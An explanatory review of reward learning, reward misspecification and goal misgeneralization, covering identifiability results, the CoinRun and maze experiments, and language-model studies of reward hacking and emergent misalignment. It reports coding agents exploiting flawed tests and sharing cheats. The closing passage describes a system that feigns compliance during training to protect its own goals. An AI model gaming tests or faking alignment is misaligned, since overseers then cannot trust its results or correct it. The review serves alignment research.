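The effects of optimizing against a flawed proxy can also accumulate over several short runs. After the coding model learned to exploit the flawed tests, 80 steps of correct training didn't erase what it had learned. If a developer alternates between a flawed checker and a better one, each period with the flawed checker may start where the previous one ended.

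Systems still encounter proxies after training stops. Deployed coding agents still have to pass automated tests, and Vaid's agents learned from their teammates' records which cheats worked, with no change to their weights. Early stopping limits what a model learns about a flawed test during training, but someone still has to fix the test before deployed agents rely on it.

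## Whether data can tell the intended objective from an easier one

To fix a flawed test, designers need to know what it should have measured. When they can't write that down, they try to learn it from people, either by watching experts at work or by asking which of two attempts is better. More of this data removes some, but not all, of the uncertainty about the intended objective, because people with different objectives can act and judge in exactly the same way.

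### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* gives a general way to determine when this ambiguity matters. It treats both the data and the intended use, such as finding the best policy, as functions of the reward. The data are sufficient for that use if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result.

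The paper works this out for several data sources, assuming unlimited data and a fixed environment:

| Data source | What it leaves open | Enough to find the best policy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect demonstrations | How much worse the other actions are | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential-based shaping, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes | Yes |
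| Noisy comparisons of complete attempts | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps that no attempt can reach | Yes |
| Comparisons by a judge who never errs | The sizes of differences | Not always |

Suppose an expert always walks straight down the four-state corridor to the goal. This behavior fits a reward of 1 at the goal, a reward of 100 there, or a small penalty for every step. It also fits a reward under which a step backward is a disaster and one under which it is a slight delay. The designer can't even learn which actions are best without assuming that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behavior, since it makes all actions equally good.

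An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the objective than one who doesn't. The usual model gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's optimal advantage (its long-term value minus that of the best action in the same state) and β measures how reliable the expert is. If β is 1 and the expert picks the better of two actions 73% of the time, their values differ by 1. How often the expert makes a mistake therefore shows how much value the mistake loses. The designer has to know β, though, because an expert for whom the differences in value are twice as large, but who is half as reliable, behaves identically.

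Noise helps with comparisons too. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A judge who never errs ranks C above B and B above A, and would do the same if B were worth 0.4. But the difference matters if the system has to choose between getting B for certain and an even chance of A or C, which is worth 0.5. A judge who errs more often on close calls would prefer C to B about 60% of the time if B is worth 0.6, and about 65% if it is worth 0.4. We can infer B's value from these rates only if the judge's errors closely follow the assumed formula.

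### Ease as a tie-breaker

If several rewards fit the data and lead to the same result in the intended use, the data give no reason to prefer any of them, so the designer can pick the one that is easiest to optimize. For example, a designer can't tell from noisily rational walks down the corridor whether the walker had the original reward or a version shaped with the ideal potential. The designer might as well train on the shaped version, which penalizes each wrong step immediately.

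However, whether two rewards count as equivalent depends on what they are used for. If a programmer submits only perfect programs, that behavior fits both the binary reward and the pass-rate reward. The two rewards agree on the best policy but rank imperfect policies differently, so the choice between them still matters for a model that will fall short of the best policy. The paper likewise suggests preserving the whole ranking of policies when the learning algorithm may not reach the optimum.

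Noisily rational demonstrations meet this stricter standard. The changes to the reward that they can't rule out don't affect how policies rank in the same environment. Such demonstrations would also distinguish the two coding rewards, because under the binary reward the programmer would be no more likely to submit a given near miss than a given program that fails every test.

### When the environment changes

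Rewards that are equivalent in one environment may not be equivalent in another. Suppose a delivery robot can choose between a long route, which is always worth 0.2, and a shortcut. In training, packages taken by the shortcut arrive intact 90% of the time and broken 10% of the time. An intact package is worth 1 and a broken one −4, so the shortcut is worth 0.5 on average. Noisily rational demonstrations can reveal that average but not the separate values of an intact and a broken package. In winter, ice raises the chance of breakage to 50%.

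| Reward for an intact package | Reward for a broken package | Shortcut's average in training | Shortcut's average on ice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (true) | −4 (true) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

On ice, the robot should switch to the long route, but it will do so only under the true reward. The reward in the middle row is given for taking the shortcut, whatever happens to the package. It is the easiest of the three to use, since nobody has to inspect the package and the amount never varies. A designer who used ease as a tie-breaker would probably choose it.

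The problem can be arbitrarily bad. If x is the reward for an intact package and y the reward for a broken one, training establishes only that 0.9x + 0.1y = 0.5. For any number L, the rewards

x = 0.625 − 0.25L and y = 2.25L − 0.625

satisfy this equation and give the shortcut an average of exactly L on ice. The paper's transfer theorem generalizes the example. Wherever an action's outcome probabilities differ from those in training, some reward that fits the training data perfectly gives that action any average one likes. Even a rise in breakage from 10% to 11% is enough, although the rewards then have to be more extreme.

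The theorem applies to any data that depend only on the long-term values of actions, including both kinds of demonstration. It also requires rewards that can depend on an action's outcome. If the designer knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but here that assumption would mean the reward couldn't depend on whether the package breaks.

Different data can solve the problem. A person who compares an intact package with a broken one gives direct information about x and y. Demonstrations on ice would add a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = −1.5, and the two equations give x = 1 and y = −4. Combining sources with different gaps always reduces the ambiguity. Within one environment, however, most sources have similar gaps, so the paper recommends collecting data from several environments.

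Designers who can't get such data can plan for the worst reward that still fits the data they have. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much this kind of ambiguity can reduce performance and optimize for the worst case. They also give an algorithm for judging which of two policies is better, with guarantees on the data and computation it needs. If the designer knows that every reward lies between −5 and 5, the shortcut's average reward on ice could be as low as about −1.9, so the robot takes the long route. Without such limits, the worst case is unbounded, and the robot would avoid any action whose outcome probabilities had changed.

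### When a means looks like an end

The standard method for learning from comparisons between clips assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. But people also think about what will happen next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of chess, where someone who cares only about winning may still prefer a clip in which a player captures the opponent's queen. A system that applies the standard assumption to this preference learns that capturing queens is good in itself.

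*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show how much damage this can do. The agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has probability ε of taking it to an instrumental state, where the reward is −1. From there, it can stay or move to the goal state, which gives a reward of M and returns it to the ordinary state.

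With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always moves on spends 15 steps in the ordinary state for every step in each of the other two. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 17 steps, an average of about 1.12 per step.

Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives a reward of 2 at the instrumental state instead of −1. Under the proxy, seeking the goal averages (20 + 2)/17 = 22/17, or about 1.29 per step, while staying at the instrumental state averages 2. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there, and the true average reward falls from 19/17 to −1, the lowest possible. Any proxy reward above 1.25 at that state has this effect. In general, the threshold is ε/(1 + ε) of the goal's reward, so the rarer the goal, the smaller the error that can cause this failure.

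Standard preference learning can make a much larger error. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and prefer the one that leads to the state with the higher value, meaning expected future reward relative to the long-run average. A method that attributes every choice to the rewards of individual states will learn these values rather than the rewards, up to a constant. If the ordinary state has a value of 0, the instrumental state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. With longer clips, the method learns some mixture of reward and value. In this example, a mixture with 13% value is enough to keep the agent from the goal.

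Potential-based shaping also uses states' values, but it pays for changes in value, so the agent can't keep collecting for the same state. The table compares average payments per step, with no discounting:

| Policy | True reward | Value used as reward | True reward plus change in value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seek the goal | 1.12 | 2.10 | 1.12 |
| Stay at the instrumental state | −1 | 16.8 | −1 |

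Reaching the instrumental state raises the value by 16.8, reaching the goal adds another 2.1, and returning to the ordinary state subtracts all 18.9. Staying in the same state changes nothing, but with a discount factor of 0.99, shaping would subtract about 0.17 for each step spent waiting in the instrumental state.

Ibarz and colleagues saw something similar in 2018 when they trained Atari agents on learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there because it received learned reward for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. An AI that learned to value the short successes might keep producing them without building up to a cure.

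They prove their result only for the three-state environment. They expect similar failures where the goal is hard to revisit, but a state that usually leads to it is easy to revisit and worth little in itself. It is still an open question how often real tasks have this structure and how closely real reward models resemble a mixture of reward and value.

### When learned advantages work as rewards

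Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, give a more favorable account. They assume people judge clips by the quality of the decisions, preferring the one whose actions come closest to the best available. Under this assumption, the standard method learns each action's optimal advantage, which measures how far it falls short of the best action, and treats it as a reward.

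This mistake is harmless if the learning is exact. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward behaves optimally. In the three-state example, moving on earns 0 and staying at the instrumental state earns about −2.12 per step. Shaping with the optimal values as potentials would produce the same rewards, so they also make learning easier. In tests on 100 small grid worlds, agents learned faster from the learned advantages than from the true reward.

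If two moves start from the same state and their outcomes are certain, preferring the better destination is the same as preferring the better decision, so the same judgments can support either account. A model that scores destinations will learn their values, while one that scores actions in each state can learn advantages, but only if something sets the best action's score to 0.

The data often don't distinguish the intended objective from an easier one, because adding the same constant to every score leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. Suppose the model learns the corridor's advantages, each 0.2 too high. Walking straight to the goal earns 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.54. Stepping back from state 1 to state 0 should earn −0.17 but earns 0.03, so shuttling between them forever earns about 1.19. The agent therefore never reaches the goal, although the scores still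 rank the actions in each state correctly.

Without discounting, whether the agent finishes depends on loops that return it to the same state. It never finishes if any loop has a positive total score, and it always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests comparing agents that treated the learned scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in 75 tests, and the highest loop total correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them.

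A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of an episode, where every further step earns 0. This brought the best action's score closer to 0 in each state. Shifting the scores by hand so that the best action gets exactly 0 removed the difference between the two kinds of agent in 90 grid worlds. The researchers don't recommend this shift in practice because it could change the best policy if people had judged the clips by total reward.

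Their account would also explain why a common shortcut works for chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next reply, ignoring how the reply affects the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is an ordinary reward, but correct if the score is an advantage, which already includes the reply's future effects. Knox and colleagues still warn against relying on the standard method, since small errors can give a system an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of a task.

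The account also depends on people understanding the environment. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure at the right edge of a grid. The person approves of moving left because they wrongly believe that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right. A system that treats this approval as an advantage will move left into the wall.

Their alternative assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards within it plus the value they expect from its final state:

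score = r₁ + r₂ + … + V(final state)

The system learns r and V together but trains only on r, so mistaken beliefs about the future go into V and do no harm. Under certain assumptions about how people's preferences fit together, any r and V that fit all the comparisons provably give an r that ranks outcomes as the person does. In a simulated grid of 25 cells, the method recovered the same goal from two people with different beliefs about the walls.

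It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to do so accurately, which is a lot for such a small grid. It learned faster from pairs of clips with the same final state, because V then cancels. The method also works if people judge clips only by the rewards within them, since V can be zero everywhere. Like the other two methods, it fails if people judge decisions by advantage and have wrong beliefs about the environment.

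Designers can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests this, for example by training people or changing the question they answer. Its grid-world experiments also included synthetic comparisons that help determine the unknown constant. The standard method then more often learned rewards that led to near-optimal behavior.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

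A reward written by a designer can be ambiguous in the same way as one learned from data. The designer had certain situations in mind, and the reward may be arbitrary in others. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behavior in the training environment:

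P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × the true return of the behavior that the written reward produces in training)

The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true rewards are plausible.

In the paper's main example, a designer trains a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt, without considering lava. Suppose the possible rewards for crossing lava are −10, 0 and 10. The designer's reward gives lava 0, but the robot can't conclude anything from this, because all three values produce the same route in training, where there is no lava. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward assumes lava gives −10 and goes around it. In effect, it relies on the written reward only where the other rewards that fit the training environment agree with it.

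The same reasoning helped when two sensors agreed in training but disagreed in testing, where one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. A robot that took its reward literally could go to the lava, while one using inverse reward design preferred a target that both sensors identified.

In a harder test, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each cell. It still avoided lava when the designer fitted the reward directly to those numbers. Every method did worse when the reward instead used a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target.

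A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest asking the designer about such cases. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which limits it to small environments. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that designers' errors follow a simple random pattern. If a designer consistently overlooked the same consideration, even in training, the method would infer the wrong reward.

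### Choosing well without recovering the reward

A system may not need to recover the reward if it only has to choose a good answer. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study a language model that samples several answers to a prompt and has to return an acceptable one. They assume each sample is acceptable with at least some fixed probability. If that probability is 10%, 47 samples will include an acceptable answer more than 99% of the time.

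Suppose every prompt has two answers. Answer A is always acceptable, while answer B is acceptable on some prompts but not others, with no pattern. No amount of data will show whether B is acceptable on a new prompt, so the full reward is impossible to learn. Choosing an acceptable answer is still easy. The system returns A if any sample is A. If every sample is B, then B is almost certainly acceptable, because the samples very likely include an acceptable answer.

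They also describe a case where learning a reward first and optimizing it later fails. The possible answers to each prompt are numbered, and every answer up to a hidden cutoff is acceptable. The cutoff varies unpredictably between prompts. The model samples only the last acceptable answer and the first unacceptable one, equally often.

A reward that labels each answer acceptable or unacceptable before the samples are available must rely on a guessed cutoff. With 100 equally likely cutoffs and random tie-breaking, selecting by this reward gives the wrong answer at least 49.5% of the time when both answers appear. A system that uses the samples needs no training examples, because it can return the lower-numbered answer, which is always acceptable if either one is.

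This failure applies to rewards with only two values. A score that fell steadily as the answer's number rose would also solve the example, and Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether real-valued rewards would be enough in general. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary reward models, which give real-valued scores, must fail.

The general method learns to compare two answers and then holds a tournament among the sampled answers. The answer with the most wins is acceptable as long as the comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable answers are correct. With three acceptable answers and five unacceptable ones, for example, each acceptable answer wins at least five comparisons, while an unacceptable one can win at most four. Comparisons between two acceptable answers can go either way, so the method doesn't have to learn which of them is better.

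They prove that this approach can succeed with finite data exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs of answers the possible rewards can rank independently. The proof assumes the true reward is among those possibilities and the samples at test time come from the same model that produced the training examples. If a developer trained the model to win the tournament, its answers could move away from those the comparisons covered, as happens in overoptimization, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

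## Whether a trained system adopts an easier goal even when the reward is right

Goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is exactly right, because two goals that call for the same behavior throughout training earn the same reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the example of an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" work equally well as goals in those mazes. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent might go to either.

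Data can leave a reward ambiguous in a similar way, but here the designer knows the reward and is uncertain about the agent's goal. The learner's inductive bias determines which goal it learns. This bias is the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to find some solutions more readily than others that fit equally well.

Training can leave an agent's goal ambiguous even when the environment contains enough information to identify what is rewarded. Suppose a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that pursues button presses and one that pursues light will both press the button as often as they can. Training selects only on behavior, so it doesn't favor either agent.

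### Why training might favor an easier goal

Hubinger and colleagues focus mainly on systems that learn to search internally for actions that serve some goal. They give several reasons to expect that goal to be a proxy for the intended one. The first is that many goals fit the training data, but only one is intended. Some unintended goal probably has a shorter description than the intended one, so training that favors policies with short descriptions would tend to favor that goal.

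A proxy goal can also reduce the computation a system needs. Evolution selected for reproduction, but it produced people who care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Disliking pain makes that calculation unnecessary. A system that has to act quickly may therefore score better in training with a proxy goal. Limited agents benefit from a substitute reward for much the same reason.

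Finally, a system may learn to pursue a proxy before the intended goal because the proxy requires fewer predictions. The system has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, but to pursue the intended goal through the proxy, it also has to predict how the proxy affects the goal. Since training improves a network in small steps, pursuing the proxy may start to increase reward sooner.

### Agents that went to the wrong place

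The first demonstrations in deep reinforcement learning came from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified games from Procgen, a set of arcade-style games that generates new levels automatically, and changed one thing between training and testing:

| Game | Training | Test | What the agent did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is in a random place | Ran to the end and generally ignored the coin |
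| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze with shapes | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and Chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chests |

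In the last game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Collecting keys was a good strategy while keys were scarce, and the agent came across them more often than it received reward.

In CoinRun, the researchers also varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. When no levels had one, the agent usually missed a coin that had moved, though less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. The problem was harder to fix in the maze. When the cheese appeared at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until that region was quite large.

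The algorithm, PPO, trains a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and an actor, which uses those estimates to learn which actions to take. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. To test whether the actor had learned the same goal, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, so an actor with the same goal would have stopped there, but it ran through the wall all 114 times. The critic had apparently learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. A designer who inspected only the critic would therefore have misjudged what the agent would do, and even a correct critic might not produce an actor with the right goal.

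To distinguish these agents from ones that simply fail in new situations, the researchers proposed a test that compares how well a path fits an agent heading for some goal with how well it fits an unoptimized policy. In a small grid, a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location had a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with about 7% for the path of a policy that got lost.

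### Whether simple policies come first

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) examined the order in which an agent learns behaviors in an open 11-by-11 grid. In the main setting, 60% of episodes placed the cheese at random and the rest put it in the top left corner. Training went through three stages, with abrupt changes between them. At first the agent moved up or left with equal probability wherever it was. Then it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese.

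The researchers measured each policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, which is lower when a wider range of network settings gives nearly the same return. Over 25 runs it averaged 28 in the first stage, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. They also proved a result for an idealized learner that updates its beliefs by a form of Bayes' rule. Leaving out smaller terms, such a learner favors a simpler, worse policy over a more complex, better one as long as

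difference in complexity > (n / ln n) × difference in regret

where n is the number of episodes and regret is the average shortfall from the best possible return.

The last two stages differ in complexity by about 200. If heading for the corner loses an average of 0.1 per episode, the idealized learner favors it for roughly the first 20,000 episodes. If the cheese is elsewhere so rarely that the loss is only 0.001, the learner favors the corner for about 3 million episodes.

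Nobody has shown that ordinary training follows this formula, so the numbers are only illustrative. Agents skipped the corner stage and went directly from the first stage to the last when the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes. The experiment supports the claim that simple policies tend to come first, but an early policy can be simple because its goal is simple or because it is crude. The argument about computing time remains untested here, and neither team showed that its agents search internally for ways to reach a goal.

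### Why average reward tolerates the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes what happens when the situations that separate two goals are rare. A level is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze layout. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns an intended return more than an amount C below the best possible.

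Real training rarely finds the exact optimum, so the paper assumes it may produce any policy whose average return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than ε, these policies include one that pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of the deployment levels are distinguishing, this policy's intended return there is more than βC below the best possible.

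Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 training mazes and elsewhere in the other. The reward for reaching it is 1, ignoring travel time. After deployment, the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes.

| | Seeks the cheese | Seeks the corner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average return in training | 1 | 0.999 |
| Average return after deployment | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest regret in any maze | 0 | 1 |

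If training stops within 0.01 of the best average return, it can end with either policy. With batches of 256 mazes, about 77% of batches would contain no maze that distinguishes the two. The theorem shows only that the average return gives too little reason to reject the corner-seeker. Whether training produces it depends on the learner's biases.

### Minimizing the worst-case regret

The proposed remedy is to judge a policy by the levels where it falls furthest short. An adversary chooses the mix of levels Λ that maximizes the policy's average regret G, and training looks for the policy π that makes this maximum as small as possible:

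min over π of (max over Λ of G(π, Λ))

When the policy is a corner-seeker, the adversary picks only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the regret is 1. A cheese-seeker has a regret of 0 in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. If training gets within 0.01 of that, the policy's regret is at most 0.01 in any maze, and so is its average regret after deployment, however often the cheese is away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this bound for any mix of the available levels. The bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of finding the worst mix.

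It matters that the adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing return, because some mazes have the cheese walled off and every policy earns 0 in them. An adversary that minimized return could fill training with those mazes, and the agent would learn nothing about the cheese. An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing them, since their regret is 0.

The guarantee holds only if the distinguishing levels are available for training and the reward is right in them. The reward can easily be wrong in situations the designer didn't foresee. The simple form of the guarantee also assumes that the policy observes the whole level, because otherwise some regret may be unavoidable.

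### How well it worked

The experiments compared ordinary random sampling of levels with two kinds of adversary. The first, PLR, keeps a collection of high-regret levels and trains the agent on them repeatedly. If it samples 10,000 mazes in the example above, about ten will have the cheese away from the corner, and a corner-seeking agent will have its highest regret in those ten. PLR can therefore return to them far more often than random sampling would. The second, ACCEL, also edits its saved levels slightly to produce similar ones.

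Both need a value for the regret. One version calculated the best possible return exactly, using a program that solves each maze. The other estimated regret as the agent's highest past return on the level minus its current average.

The researchers used three grid-world games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Agents trained on randomly sampled levels learned the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests. In Cheese on a Dish, where a dish marked the cheese's usual location, they needed only about 1% to learn the intended goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods learned the intended goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

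The weaker versions still failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, because PLR can't replay a level it has never sampled. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits also couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the problem even if the original training mix had no distinguishing levels. But someone has to let the editor move the cheese, which requires some idea of what might differ after deployment.

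Estimating regret caused a worse failure in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL performed worse than random sampling. Suppose a level has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it still opens one on average, its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret is the reward it misses by leaving two chests closed. In levels with few chests, the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance, so the adversary had little evidence that it could do better. Using exact regret avoids this problem, but few real tasks come with a program that computes the best possible result.

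### Why the fastest lessons may not reveal the goal

A curriculum based on success rates favors tasks the agent completes about half of the time. This can lead it away from the tasks that matter for the goal, as in these three mazes:

| Maze | Success rate p | Reward variance p(1 − p) | Exact regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheese in the corner, difficult route | 50% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Cheese elsewhere, found only by accident | 5% | 0.0475 | 0.95 |
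| Cheese walled off | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Selection by variance favors the first maze, while selection by regret favors the second. If the agent never finds the cheese in the second maze, its success rate doesn't distinguish that maze from the impossible one. Neither does an estimate of regret based on the agent's own best result, but a single accidental success would raise that estimate from 0 to nearly 1.

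The second maze may also do little to speed up learning. A corner-seeking agent can already find its way through mazes, and correcting its goal would raise its average training return by only 0.001. A developer who judges a curriculum by how quickly that average rises would hardly notice if such mazes were missing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that selecting for learnability might help if it happened to pick distinguishing levels, but they note that nobody had studied this approach for this problem.

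### Language models and ambiguous rewards

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes an experiment with language models that closely reproduces the CoinRun setup. The researchers turned grade-school math problems into multiple-choice questions and made option A correct in all 1,266 training questions. The reward was right each time, but solving the problem and always choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 questions with the correct option in a random position.

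After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The same model scored 67% after training on shuffled options. Llama 3.1-8B's score also fell, to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, so the outcome depended on the model and not only on its size.

Some models could still do the mathematics. According to a judge model, Qwen2.5-3B gave reasoning that supported the correct solution but then chose the wrong option in 66% of its answers, compared with 6% after ordinary training. A simpler check, which looked for the right number at the end of the reasoning, found a rate of 19%, so the true rate is uncertain. The training also began with a stage in which models gave only a letter, which may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

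The habit of choosing A spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after ordinary training. On a question about whether to do something harmful, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that option was A and never when it was B. A further 200 steps of training on shuffled questions repaired some models, but two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the general-knowledge questions. Mishra and colleagues warn that a model can look repaired on its training task and remain biased elsewhere. "Choose A" may be better described as a habit than a goal, but the reward failed to rule it out for the same reason.

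In emergent misalignment, training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. This is also evidence about what models learn easily, though the reward isn't correct here because the training data are harmful. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn to misbehave only in the narrow area, but that general misbehavior is a more stable and efficient solution. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a summary of the same work, adds that the narrowly misaligned model became generally misaligned when training continued without the penalty that had kept its misbehavior narrow.

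*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested different learning schedules but found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. A model's internal activations before the harmful training partly predicted its behavior afterward. Which solution is easier for a pretrained model therefore seems to depend partly on what it has already learned, and the easier one can be the broader one.

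### Whether more varied training would solve it

Much of the evidence supports the skeptical view that all these agents just needed more varied training data. Moving the coin in 2% of levels helped greatly in CoinRun, and shuffling the answer options would have prevented the preference for A.

However, the Procgen games were already varied enough for agents to handle levels they had never seen. Thousands of arrangements of walls and enemies don't separate "get the coin" from "move right" if the coin is always at the end. The data have to vary in a way that separates the two goals, and a designer who hasn't thought of the unintended goal may not know what to vary.

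AI systems can help detect when training leaves the intended goal ambiguous. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, showed GPT-4 Turbo examples of an agent's behavior in the cheese maze and asked how the training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable as goals. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with randomly placed cheese, had the model compare pairs of attempts, and fitted a reward model to its preferences. They used this reward for the rest of the training, still in the original mazes.

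The agent pursued the cheese more reliably for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese could appear in training. It did not improve when the cheese was always in the same place, because a reward that penalizes ignoring the cheese has no effect if going to the corner always means reaching the cheese. Varied data had improved the reward, but the agent still needed training situations in which the two goals called for different actions.

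Finding enough of these situations gets harder as the intended goal gets more complex. About a million binary descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles that number. A designer doesn't need a separate situation for each unintended goal, because one well-chosen situation can rule out many at once. But Hubinger and colleagues expect that ruling out every simpler goal would be very difficult when the intended one is complicated.

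They also describe a possibility that varied training might not catch. A capable system could learn what its training rewards and comply to keep training from changing its own, different goal. Its regret would be low in every training level, including those designed to separate the two goals. The minimax guarantee covers only situations the adversary can reproduce, so it doesn't cover what the system does after training if the system can recognize that training has ended.
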